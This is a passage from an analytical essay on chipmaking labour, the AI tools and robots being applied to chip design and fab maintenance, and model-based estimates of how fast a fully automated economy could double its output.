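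Manufacturing labour is a tiny part of what chip buyers pay for. TSMC spends about $500 on it per wafer. At that rate, the 61,000 processor wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips require about $31 million of labour, or perhaps a few times more because they are among TSMC's most advanced. The servers and networking for the same gigawatt cost $40 billion to $50 billion.

### Wages paid further up the chain

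When TSMC buys an EUV machine, part of the price pays the people at ASML who assemble it. Another part goes to Zeiss, which pays its mirror makers and buys materials from companies that have their own workers. TSMC records all of this as the cost of a machine. Direct labour is the work a fab pays for in wages, and embodied labour is the work that went into everything it buys.

The number of direct jobs in the chip industry depends on which firms are counted as suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023) counts 345,000 direct jobs in the American industry, including 30,000 people who make chipmaking tools and 9,000 who write chip-design software. An earlier count for the association treated both groups as suppliers and found 277,000 direct jobs in 2020, out of 1.9 million that the industry supported. Neither of these earlier figures measures embodied labour,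 because the first leaves out suppliers and the second includes jobs in the shops and restaurants where chip workers spend their pay.

An invented example shows how much embodied labour could matter. A fab spends $100, with $15 going to wages and $85 to machines, buildings, materials and power. Each supplier spends a quarter of what it receives on wages and half on its own suppliers. The remaining quarter covers profit, taxes and payments for land and minerals. Suppliers' wages along the whole chain total 85 × 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $42.50, nearly three times the fab's own.

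| Whose labour becomes free | Saving on $100 | Chips for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| The fab's | $15 | 1.18 times as many |
| The fab's and its suppliers' | $36 | 1.57 times |
| Their suppliers' as well | $47 | 1.88 times |
| Everyone's | $57.50 | 2.35 times |

The shares are guesses, but ASML's figures suggest they are reasonable. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. If each employee cost €120,000 a year, wages would take 16 per cent of sales, and much of the rest would go to suppliers, who also pay wages.

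The savings reach the fab only if suppliers lower their prices, and they might not, because a company that automates has little reason to charge less while chips are scarce. TSMC itself kept about 60 per cent of its 2025 revenue after manufacturing costs.

Embodied labour matters for the chip production loop even where the wages are small, because automating the whole chain could let the industry expand faster as well as make chips cheaper. If robots ran TSMC's fabs but people still made the tools, TSMC could build new fabs only as fast as those people could equip them. If machines did the work at every supplier too, the industry could expand without first finding and training more people.

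### Five hundred people for Arizona

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021. By July 2023 the shell was finished, but there were too few workers who knew how to install the machines. Mark Liu, the chairman at the time, told investors about the problem on an earnings call (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). He said he might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers*). The company decided to send about 500 people with experience of installing such machines (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025*).

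The fab started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised schedule and about three and a half years after construction began. TSMC told reporters that an advanced fab of that size normally takes two and a half to three years, according to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*, so the delay was six months to a year. Liu also mentioned other setbacks, so the shortage of installers may not explain the whole delay.

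At $200,000 each, 500 installers would cost $100 million a year. If, without them, a fab able to make the processors for a gigawatt of compute each year opened six months late, half a gigawatt of processors would arrive late. Half a gigawatt of compute rents for about $6 billion a year. That rent also has to pay for memory, servers and a data centre, so the installers' work is worth less than $6 billion, but the rest of the investment is delayed until they finish.

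Sending people from Taiwan worked for one fab but would be harder to repeat everywhere at once, because the same installers can't work in Phoenix and Kaohsiung at the same time. In July 2026 TSMC was building 18 or 19 fabs. If each needed 500 experienced installers at once, the company would have to find at least 9,000, equal to more than a third of its technicians. The real number is surely smaller, since the fabs are at different stages and Taiwan has plenty of trained crews. Arizona's second fab should also be easier to equip than its first. TSMC has brought the second fab's schedule forward and expects volume production there in the second half of 2027.

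### How short of people the industry is

Industry groups predict shortages. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected American chip companies to create about 85,000 technical jobs between 2023 and 2030, and thought 67,000 might go unfilled. The unfilled jobs would include 26,400 for technicians and 27,300 for engineers. McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* finds that only about 1,500 engineers and 1,000 technicians join the American industry each year, and that the industry will need 88,000 engineers by 2029.

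SEMI, another industry association, estimates that chip companies worldwide will have to hire about a million more skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. The article warns of a shortfall of a million, but that seems to confuse the workers companies need to hire with those they won't find. The regional shortages it lists for the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific add up to somewhat over a third of a million.

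I read these forecasts as warnings about what happens if nobody reacts. The American one assumes that students will keep completing degrees at the current rate, and it comes from an association that wants government money for training and easier visas for engineers. Easier visas might reduce the shortage a lot. By the association's figures, about 16,000 foreign engineers with a master's degree or doctorate leave the United States every year, while the shortage it predicts at those levels is about 17,000 for the whole period to 2030.

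Companies' actions give mixed evidence of a labour shortage. TSMC increased its workforce by 8 per cent in 2025, and only 2.9 per cent of its employees left, so it can still recruit and keep people. But Taiwan fined it several times that year because staff worked longer than the law allows. In June 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said he worried that Taiwan's low birth rate would leave the industry without enough engineers and technicians, according to Focus Taiwan.

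ASML is cutting about 1,700 jobs, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). The company is removing some leadership roles and reorganising its engineers, but it expects to keep growing in manufacturing, customer support and sales. This pattern does not fit a general labour shortage. The industry seems to be short of people with particular skills, many of which involve working on physical machines.

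### Skills that take years to replace

The best example is Zeiss's mirror makers, who may number fewer than a thousand. Dylan Patel says Zeiss can't train new ones quickly. He compares them with the workers who supply America's electricity, who do much simpler work and number perhaps 100,000 or more, but still struggled when demand for power began to grow by 2 per cent a year.

If 100 more trained people allowed Zeiss to make 10% more mirrors, and every other supplier kept up, ASML could build about seven more EUV machines a year. Each year's extra machines could make 2 gigawatts of chips annually. The extra wages at Zeiss would be perhaps €15 million a year.

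The pay of Zeiss's mirror makers is a poor guide to how much production would stop without them. Pay rises when employers compete for workers, but no other company makes these mirrors, so a mirror maker who leaves Zeiss has a skill that hardly anyone else can use.

Zeiss also needs space and equipment, so hiring more people might not be enough. ASML has said that it can make only as many lithography machines as Zeiss's capacity allows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Zeiss broke ground on an expansion of its main site in May 2022. The first new building opened in July 2026. ZEISS (2026) describes it as an office building and says others will follow in stages. ZEISS's *Annual Report 2024/25* mentions tight labour markets and the retirement of the baby-boom generation, but rates the staffing risk to the group as only moderate.

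Process engineers have more choice of employer, and their moves show how much a few of them can matter. In the 2024 interview with Patel, Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, describes how Liang Mong Song, a leading researcher at TSMC, lost a contest to become head of research and left for Samsung, taking a group of engineers with him. Samsung caught up and won back a large part of Apple's business. Liang later joined the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which also advanced very fast. Both companies were spending heavily anyway, so Liang can't take all the credit, but spending alone had not closed the gap with TSMC before he arrived.

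TSMC responded to Samsung by adding labour. According to Jon Y, it put part of its research staff on a night shift for a year or two so that experiments ran around the clock, and it pulled ahead again. Night-shift wages are trivial compared with the cost of a fab, but the extra work got the next generation of chips into production sooner.

Labour is a small share of TSMC's costs, so it has little effect on the price of chips. But it can have a large effect on when they arrive, because a fab can be delayed while it waits for installers, as in Arizona. For the revenue–compute loop in 2026, timing matters more than price, because buyers would pay far more than the cost of making a chip to get it sooner.

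Clean rooms and machines limit TSMC more than labour does today, and it can still find people for most jobs. But the wait for machines is partly due to a shortage of people to make them. Using AI to halve the time it takes to train a mirror maker or an installer might raise chip production more than using it to replace every operator in TSMC's fabs.

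## Whether AI and robots can do the work of chip factories

AI is already good at the chip work that people do on computers. It has barely started on the work of technicians, installers and mirror makers, whose skills the industry finds hardest to replace.

### Designing a chip

Google made the best-known early attempt to use AI to design chips. Its AlphaChip method, published in 2021, learned by trial and error how to arrange blocks of circuitry on a chip, and Google used the layouts in several generations of its TPU. Other researchers disputed whether AlphaChip beat existing software. Arranging blocks is only one step in designing a chip, and engineers did the rest.

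In 2026 AI agents began to take chip designs from a written brief to a complete layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word description of a processor and had a layout ready for manufacture 12 hours later. Two months later, their *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that a new version of the agent could handle tasks 80 times as large. In August the Californian start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator. In November a start-up presented Frostbite, a new kind of processor that its agents had designed, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026).

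| Design | What people supplied | AI's working time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a processor | A 219-word brief | 12 hours | About as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011 |
| VerTQ, an accelerator for language models | A short brief, a research paper and existing software | 80 hours | Works in simulation; laid out for an FPGA |
| Redwood, an AI accelerator | A specification by two architects | Under two weeks | Runs AI models on an FPGA |
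| Frostbite, a processor | 25 test programs | – | 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor |

All these results come from simulations or from FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls Redwood a prototype and a projection. Frostbite's agents could tune their design on only ten of the 25 test programs, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). On the other 15, the design's advantage fell to 3.83 times, so most of the gain carried over to programs the agents had not used for tuning. However, the comparison was with a basic processor, not the best on sale.

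Manufacturing is the hard test because mistakes are permanent. According to Krishna and colleagues, getting a new chip ready for the fab normally takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million. The masks that carry the patterns for a 2-nanometre chip cost over $30 million, and a serious bug means buying new ones. Checking therefore takes much of the effort. The VerTQ team had only enough servers to simulate passages of 64 tokens, or word fragments, though a real user might need 32,000. A doctoral researcher at KAIST, a South Korean university, says automating one research task with AI agents takes up to two weeks, and checking the results properly takes about three months (박 and 황 (2026), in *"HBM 설계도 AI가 돕는다"…김정호 교수, 반도체 연구실의 변화 공개*).

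People also still choose what to build. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and tested the design. But the agents are improving quickly, and some of the gains don't need better models. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote each design in a higher-level language first and refined the circuits afterwards. Over 11 tasks, their designs ran 2.6 times as fast as designs by agents that described the circuits directly.

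The most important commercial example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running its models. OpenAI says its own models helped to get the chip from design to production in nine months, half the usual minimum. Broadcom's experienced designers also worked on it, so we can't tell how much of the time saved was due to AI. More companies will soon have AI tools for chip design. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, plans to make its design agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). TSMC has previewed a kit that combines AI agents with its own manufacturing expertise (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*).

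If AI cut the time to design a chip from two years to one, every chip on sale would contain ideas a year newer. Performance per dollar improves by about 49 per cent a year, so buyers would get a one-time gain of about 49 per cent in computing power for their money. Afterwards chips would improve at the old rate, unless AI also found better ideas or helped TSMC develop new manufacturing processes sooner.

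### Trying out recipes

A manufacturing process is harder to develop than a chip design because engineers have to discover how real gases and materials behave. Etching at the memory maker SK hynix takes at least five steps, and the result depends on the gas, temperature and pressure at each. With only ten possible recipes for each of five steps, an engineer would have 100,000 combinations to consider.

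SK hynix has trained an AI model to predict the shape that etching will leave, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*. The model produces similar results to a conventional simulation in less time, so engineers can try more recipes on a computer and make fewer trial wafers. The company also calculates heat and mechanical stress in a chip more than 30 times faster than before, but it did this by moving the work from ordinary processors to GPUs. TSMC got a similar speed-up in lithography in 2024, when it began using Nvidia's cuLitho software to calculate its mask patterns. Nvidia reported that the software was about 45 to 60 times as fast as the old method.

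Kim Jung-hwan, who leads the SK hynix team, says new tools and materials arrive with each year's products, so a model stays accurate for a much shorter time than in other industries. There are also few measurements to train it on, so his team trains a model on a little data and then uses it to generate more. The generated data can fill the gaps between conditions engineers have already measured, but it is less likely to reveal what an untested material will do.

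Suppose a new process needs ten rounds of trial wafers and each round takes three months. If simulation replaced four rounds, development would take 18 months instead of 30. Faster computers would not shorten the remaining six rounds.

### Finding the fault

Fabs collect huge amounts of data from their machines, which makes fault-finding a good job for AI. Over eight months, Intel used AI agents to monitor important equipment in its fabs. The agents found signs of trouble 30 per cent faster than before, and in one case saved about $7.5 million a year, according to 이 (2026), in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*.

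An etching machine that processes 50 wafers an hour would damage 500 if nobody noticed a fault for ten hours. An agent that noticed it 30 per cent sooner would save 150 of them, though somebody would still have to repair the machine. That saving is useful, but each further 30 per cent cut in detection time would save fewer wafers, because the total cannot exceed 500.

### Reaching inside the machine

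Industry sources cited in 金融界's *三星电子成立半导体工厂机器人团队，计划2028年启动内部部署* (2026) say the main production stages in chip fabs are 90 per cent automated, and packaging and testing 80 per cent. These figures probably measure the share of production steps that are automated rather than the share of labour hours, since fabs still employ thousands of people. Much of the remaining work is replacing worn parts and maintaining machines.

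Samsung has set up a team to give some of this work to robots. It plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to be the first target. Technicians do this work on a schedule, before anything breaks, so a robot could practise the same procedure many times and start when the machine is free. Emergency repairs would be harder, because the technician first has to work out what is wrong.

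Another part of Samsung has built a humanoid robot for precise factory work and plans to show it in January 2027. A motor connected directly to each finger joint lets the robot turn objects and adjust its grip. Samsung plans to use such robots in its own factories first, and to have AI run all its factories by 2030, according to *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026). These are targets, and the board saw a 90-minute demonstration of the robot only in late November.

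### What robots could do in 2026

About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat a fixed movement, which is enough to weld a car door but not to repair a machine. A maintenance robot has to find a part, judge how tightly it is held and change its plan if something sticks.

Robots that adapt in this way have begun to do paid work, one narrow task at a time. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) gives figures from the robot makers. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric in clothing factories and succeed 97 per cent of the time, but only with one type of fabric and product. Aitu expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. At an electronics manufacturer, PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours. At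 a car-parts factory, it cut threads into holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu's general manager says that humanoid robots still can't run a whole production process without people.

Homes are harder for robots because every one is different. In September 2026 the American company Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. A version that had not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour finished it in 9 per cent of trials.

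One faultless day is limited evidence of a robot's reliability. A robot that failed on average once in every 760 tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,283 in a row. The table shows how different failure rates would affect longer jobs if any failed step ruined the whole job.

| Failures per step | Success on a 20-step job | Success on a 200-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 54% | 0.2% |
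| 1 in 760 | 97% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% |

Robots can correct many mistakes, so real results could be much better. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, but if it drops a screw into the vacuum chamber of an etching machine, technicians may have to take the machine apart and clean it before production can restart.

### A clean room compared with a bedroom

A fab is easier for a robot than a home in most other ways. The floor plan doesn't change, the lighting is constant, and dozens of identical machines stand in known positions. Software already tracks every wafer and can direct a robot to the machine that needs attention. A robot must not shed dust from its joints and cables, but a well-sealed robot might be cleaner than a person. People shed skin and hair, which is why fab workers wear suits that cover almost their whole body.

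Maintaining the machines is the difficult part to automate, because they are expensive and some repairs are rare. Suppose a robot's mistake stops an EUV machine for a week. Making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half of these machines, and a gigawatt rents for about $12.5 billion a year. If EUV machines were the bottleneck, the stoppage would prevent the production of chips that could have rented for nearly $70 million a year. That is about what TSMC pays 500 average employees a year, so a robot that replaced a few technicians would have to be extremely reliable to justify the risk.

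High chip prices make mistakes more expensive, but they are still supposed to persuade owners to automate because they also make faster repairs more valuable. If a robot could start a repair at three in the morning and get the same machine running a day sooner, the extra chips could rent for about $10 million a year. The case for robots is therefore much better where machines wait for scarce technicians than where a good technician is already on duty. Even then, most of the money would go to whoever rents out the chips, and TSMC would get only part of it.

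### Building sites and mirrors

Construction sites change every day, so a robot building a fab would not have the fixed, mapped surroundings that would help it inside a finished one. The robot makers' results with fabric, towels and seat belts are also little evidence of whether robots can weld pipes for ultra-pure gases.

The machines are installed after the building goes up. SK hynix expects to open the first clean room at its new site in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2027 and to produce the first wafers for sale in the last quarter of that year, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). That leaves eight to ten months to install and adjust the machines. If robots halved that time, the fab would start production four or five months sooner, provided the machines arrived in time.

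EUV machines and their mirrors may be the last things robots learn to make. Zeiss makes so few mirrors that a robot would get little practice, and each failed mirror wastes months of work. Zeiss also has few mirrors over which to spread the cost of automation. A tenfold increase in demand would change this, but people would first have to make enough mirrors for the EUV machines in the additional fabs.

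### Whose knowledge trains the robot

Fab workers pass on much of their skill in person and chipmakers keep the rest secret, so AI developers have little to train a robot on. Cameras and sensors could record the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, suggests that workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones. The robot maker Figure's result of 56 per cent with the recordings, compared with 9 per cent without them, is good evidence that this kind of data helps robots. Technicians would also have to explain their reasoning as they worked, because a video doesn't show why they suspected a particular valve.

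Rare repairs would still be a problem. If each of the world's 300 or so EUV machines needed a certain repair once every five years, cameras could record it 60 times a year. A chipmaker with 30 machines would see it only six times a year. ASML's field engineers work on everyone's machines, so ASML could collect far more examples than any customer or AI developer, but its customers would have to let it film inside their fabs.

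Chipmakers might agree, since some already share data with suppliers they trust. 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다* that Samsung gives more than 60 suppliers its process data in real time and sees this as groundwork for fabs without people. Samsung is also the largest shareholder in a robot company, so it can train robots on its own fabs without revealing their secrets to an AI developer. But if each chipmaker used only its own data, its robots would learn more slowly than if the companies pooled their recordings.

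The technicians may be harder to persuade than their employers. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) links Samsung's plans to a costly dispute over bonuses. Workers who suspect that their recordings will train their replacements have good reason to refuse, or to ask for a lot of money, which chipmakers could afford. Paying each of TSMC's roughly 24,000 technicians $50,000 to take part would cost $1.2 billion, about 2.5 per cent of what TSMC spent on making chips in 2025.

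### Why an owner might wait, and what would help

The owner of a fab running at full capacity has little reason to experiment with robots. Even free labour would save TSMC at most about 15 per cent of its manufacturing costs, and a bad week of production could cost it more than the robots would save. The obvious place to start is with tasks where mistakes would cost little, such as carrying parts, inspecting pumps and cleaning machines that are already switched off.

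Robots could also practise outside production. SK hynix is building a test fab at Yongin where suppliers can try their products under production conditions, and robots could practise in a similar fab. A chipmaker with an old fab could let them take apart machines it no longer needs. This would help less with the newest machines, but the robots could learn to handle bolts, seals and hoses without risking valuable wafers.

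Chipmakers could change their fabs to make the work easier for robots. The rivals Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly working together on a common way to charge mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). This is a small step, but it would let robot makers build one product for all three companies. Toolmakers could go further and put the parts that wear out into cartridges, which a simple robot arm could swap without anything like a human hand.

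Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid, because today's equipment is designed for people, and more efficient shapes to take over later. That shift could come fairly soon for EUV machines, because by Dylan Patel's estimates about 60 per cent of those in use in 2030 haven't been built yet, and ASML could in principle design them for robots. But ASML can hardly keep up with orders, and its customers might not accept a redesign that delayed their machines by even a few months.

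### AI in the worker's ear

Chipmakers could get some of the benefit without robots. Forethought describes a stage in which people do the physical work and AI directs them, as in Carl Shulman's example of the worker with a headset. The AI also compares recordings from the whole factory to find better ways of working, and it can coordinate hundreds of people and change the plan when someone falls behind. This stage requires only smarter AI, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it before fully automated factories.

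They estimate how much it would raise physical output across the economy by multiplying three gains:

- More productive workers, about 2 times. The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI could bring everyone close to their level.
- Better-run organisations, about 3 times. The best companies are roughly three times as productive as the average.
- More manual workers, about 2 times, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work.

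The product is 12, which they round to about 10 and call a rough estimate. It may be too high. A top company may be more productive because it hires better workers, in which case the first two gains partly count the same thing, or because it owns better machines, which advice from an AI can't supply. On the other hand, AI might direct people to work better than anyone does today.

The tenfold gain would be much smaller in an existing fab, because machines do most of the production. If the critical machines run 90 per cent of the time and AI-directed technicians halve the stoppages, the machines would run 95 per cent of the time and output would rise by a factor of 1.06. If 80 per cent of a leading fab's chips work, perfect management could raise its output of working chips by a factor of 1.25 at most. A weaker rival, where 50 per cent of chips work, could gain a factor of 1.6 by catching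 up. More workers would add nothing if the machines already had enough people to look after them.

| Gain in output | Whole economy (Forethought) | Leading fab | Weaker fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Better-run organisation | 3 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three together | About 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The fab figures are invented, and AI could exceed them if it found recipes that let each machine process more wafers an hour. Even so, a gain of 30 to 70 per cent seems a more reasonable guess for an existing fab than a tenfold one. The weaker fab gains more because it has more to learn, but TSMC keeps that knowledge secret. An AI that worked in both companies' fabs could in theory pass the knowledge on, so TSMC has good reason to prevent this.

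Forethought's estimate fits the building of new fabs better, because people do more of that work. TSMC sent 500 experienced installers to Arizona. If AI guidance allowed 50 of them to lead 450 newcomers, the 500 could equip ten fabs at once. Electricians and pipefitters could also become much less scarce if people from other jobs could learn parts of the work in weeks. The fabs would still need ASML's machines, so the number of ASML assemblers and Zeiss mirror makers would have to grow in the same way.

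Some evidence suggests that AI can guide beginners through chip work, but it covers only work done at a computer. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students with no experience designed chips in groups with the help of an AI agent. All eight groups had a working design after 90 minutes. The designs were simple and used an old 130-nanometre process, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

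TSMC could run a similar test on physical work fairly cheaply. Some of its staff already get help from distant colleagues through wearable devices, and an AI could take those colleagues' place. The company could ask two groups of new technicians to maintain the same kind of machine, one with remote help from an experienced person and the other with help from an AI. It would then compare how long the machines stood idle and how many wafers the machines later ruined. If the group helped by the AI did as well, chipmakers could expand their workforce much faster than they can train people today, even if the robots planned for 2028 are late.

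## How fast chip production could grow without human labour

If AI and robots could do every job in making chips, from mining copper to repairing EUV machines, the industry could make its own workers as well as its factories. How fast it grew would then depend on how long the existing machines took to produce a second set of everything, including the power plants that run them.

### An economy of machines and electricity

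Economists study this with input-output tables, which record what each industry uses to make its product. The table below describes an invented economy with two industries.

| Industry | Yearly output | Electricity it uses | Machines it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine factories | 100 machines | 50 GWh | 100 |
| Power plants | 50 GWh | None | 100 |

The economy has 200 machines and makes 100 a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 20 of the new ones replace them and 80 are left for expansion. The stock grows by 40 per cent a year and doubles in about 1.7 years, provided each new machine starts work at once.

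A sector's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce as much of the sector's output as went into building that equipment, including what suppliers used. Suppose an economy consists of power plants and machine factories. The power plants contain 100 machines that took 50 GWh to make, and they generate that much electricity in one year. The machine factories also take one year to make as many machines as they contain. But the whole economy takes two years to copy itself, even if nothing wears out, because the factories have to equip the power plants as well. A sector's payback time therefore sets an upper limit on growth, and actual growth can be much slower.

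If every machine needed an operator and there were only 200 people, this economy could not grow at all. Suppose instead that robots operate the machines, and that making a robot takes a tenth of the resources needed to make a machine. Growth is then 35 per cent a year instead of 40, because the factories also have to make robots, but it can continue past 200 machines.

A machine can earn back its price much faster than machines can produce a copy of it. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* reports that an EUV machine sold for $225 million can produce over $650 million of finished wafers a year, although making those wafers involves many other costs. The buyer may recover the price quickly, but the machine only helps make wafers, so the next EUV machine still has to come from ASML.

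### A whole economy that copies itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation with real data in a series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started from the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and added data on the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then replaced human workers with robots and compute. A $30,000 robot body, working nearly all the time, does the physical work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight GPUs, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. The figure of 130 depends on how much computation a human brain does, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000.

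Binder's program computes the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested everything it made. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row adds something to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | At today's operating hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and compute instead of free labour | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
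| Construction and delivery times | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These figures assume no new technology beyond the automation itself, and an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Quadrupling the average wait for buildings to two years would raise the doubling time with round-the-clock operation from about 13 months to only 17, before counting the higher cost of mining.

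How much people would consume is harder to predict. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. He estimates that if an automated economy reinvested half its output, both output and consumption would double every 20 months. Rivalry between countries could push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at his maximum rate, one that reinvested everything would, after two years, produce about twice as much as one that reinvested half.

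### Old steel mills and disposable machines

Binder then let the production methods change, and the doubling time fell to between four and eight months. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments, and AI could run average plants more like the best ones. Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner, since there is little reason to build a machine to last 30 years if the economy doubles every year and would be a billion times larger by then.

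Very cheap robot labour could also make some old production methods attractive again. Manufacturers replaced workers with machines because wages were high. A steel mill in 1947, for example, employed more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each tonne of steel.

Some of these gains are little more than guesses, because they rely on an AI model's estimates of how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. The gains also apply better to steel than to chips, since nobody can make an AI chip with 1947 methods. A fab without human workers might not need changing rooms and offices, but it would still need lithography machines.

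### Why the first doubling is slow

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for copying itself quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output, but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would have to rise from about 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. The few existing machine makers would first have to build more machine factories.

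Electricity generation takes longest to expand, because it is already a large industry and its plants need a lot of equipment. According to Binder, it would double about four years after full automation and double again two years later. He expects the number of robots to grow from almost none to tens of millions in a few years.

The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors build a separate robot economy that reinvests all its output. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 per cent of national output each year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 per cent. A smaller robot economy needs more doublings to reach the same size, but each doubling takes the same time whatever the economy's size. If investors had robots that could do all the work, AI revenue could therefore start the process without paying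 for most of it.

The calculation doesn't estimate when such robots will exist. Someone who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder's growth rates describe what would follow from full automation, and they could be correct even if it never happens.

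### Energy and raw materials

Energy has the longest payback times of the sectors Binder examined. In an automated economy that runs around the clock but otherwise uses familiar methods, the payback time is about 40 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for power generation, 29 for machine tools and 10 for compute. If solar panels like today's supplied all the power, the payback time for electricity would rise to 1.6 years, and the doubling time for the whole economy would rise from about seven months to 17 months.

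Free energy would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because the economy would still have to copy its steel mills and machine factories.

Solar power could become much quicker to build. Binder outlines a solar panel made of thin plastic film that lasts only a year. In about ten days, it could generate as much energy as it took to make the panel, its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The design needs a kind of solar cell that no one yet makes in quantity. Even if the design worked, he thinks robots and chips might then hold back growth, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

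Oil is the raw material most likely to run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that 1,500 billion barrels remain, while building five times today's stock of equipment and buildings with current methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. A reader objected that companies can make oil from coal or gas. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes. Burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

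Metals would get more expensive, but this wouldn't stop growth. Copper ore now contains about 0.5 per cent copper. In an economy ten times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15 per cent, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since an aluminium cable carries the same current at half the weight, though it has to be thicker. Mining dysprosium, which helps motor magnets withstand heat, could take seven times as much equipment, because miners would have to dig up large amounts of other rare earths to get it.

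Electronics makers need gold and silver, and another reader calculated that extracting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. In one of the less extreme cases in Binder's tables, mining iron, gold, silver and similar ores takes 20 times as much equipment, and the economy's doubling time rises from 10.6 months to 12.9. This case may be too mild for gold, because mining it from common rock could be far more than 20 times as expensive. But manufacturers would use less gold and recycle more long before they had to mine common rock.

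Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow to very roughly 100,000 times its current level, or about 17 doublings, before it uses up the energy available on Earth.

### How the calculation treats chips

In Binder's table, the economy's doubling time with round-the-clock operation rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years if robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers takes ten times as much compute. Yet he expects that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, because electronics make up about 6 per cent of output in his fastest-growing economy and data centres only half a per cent.

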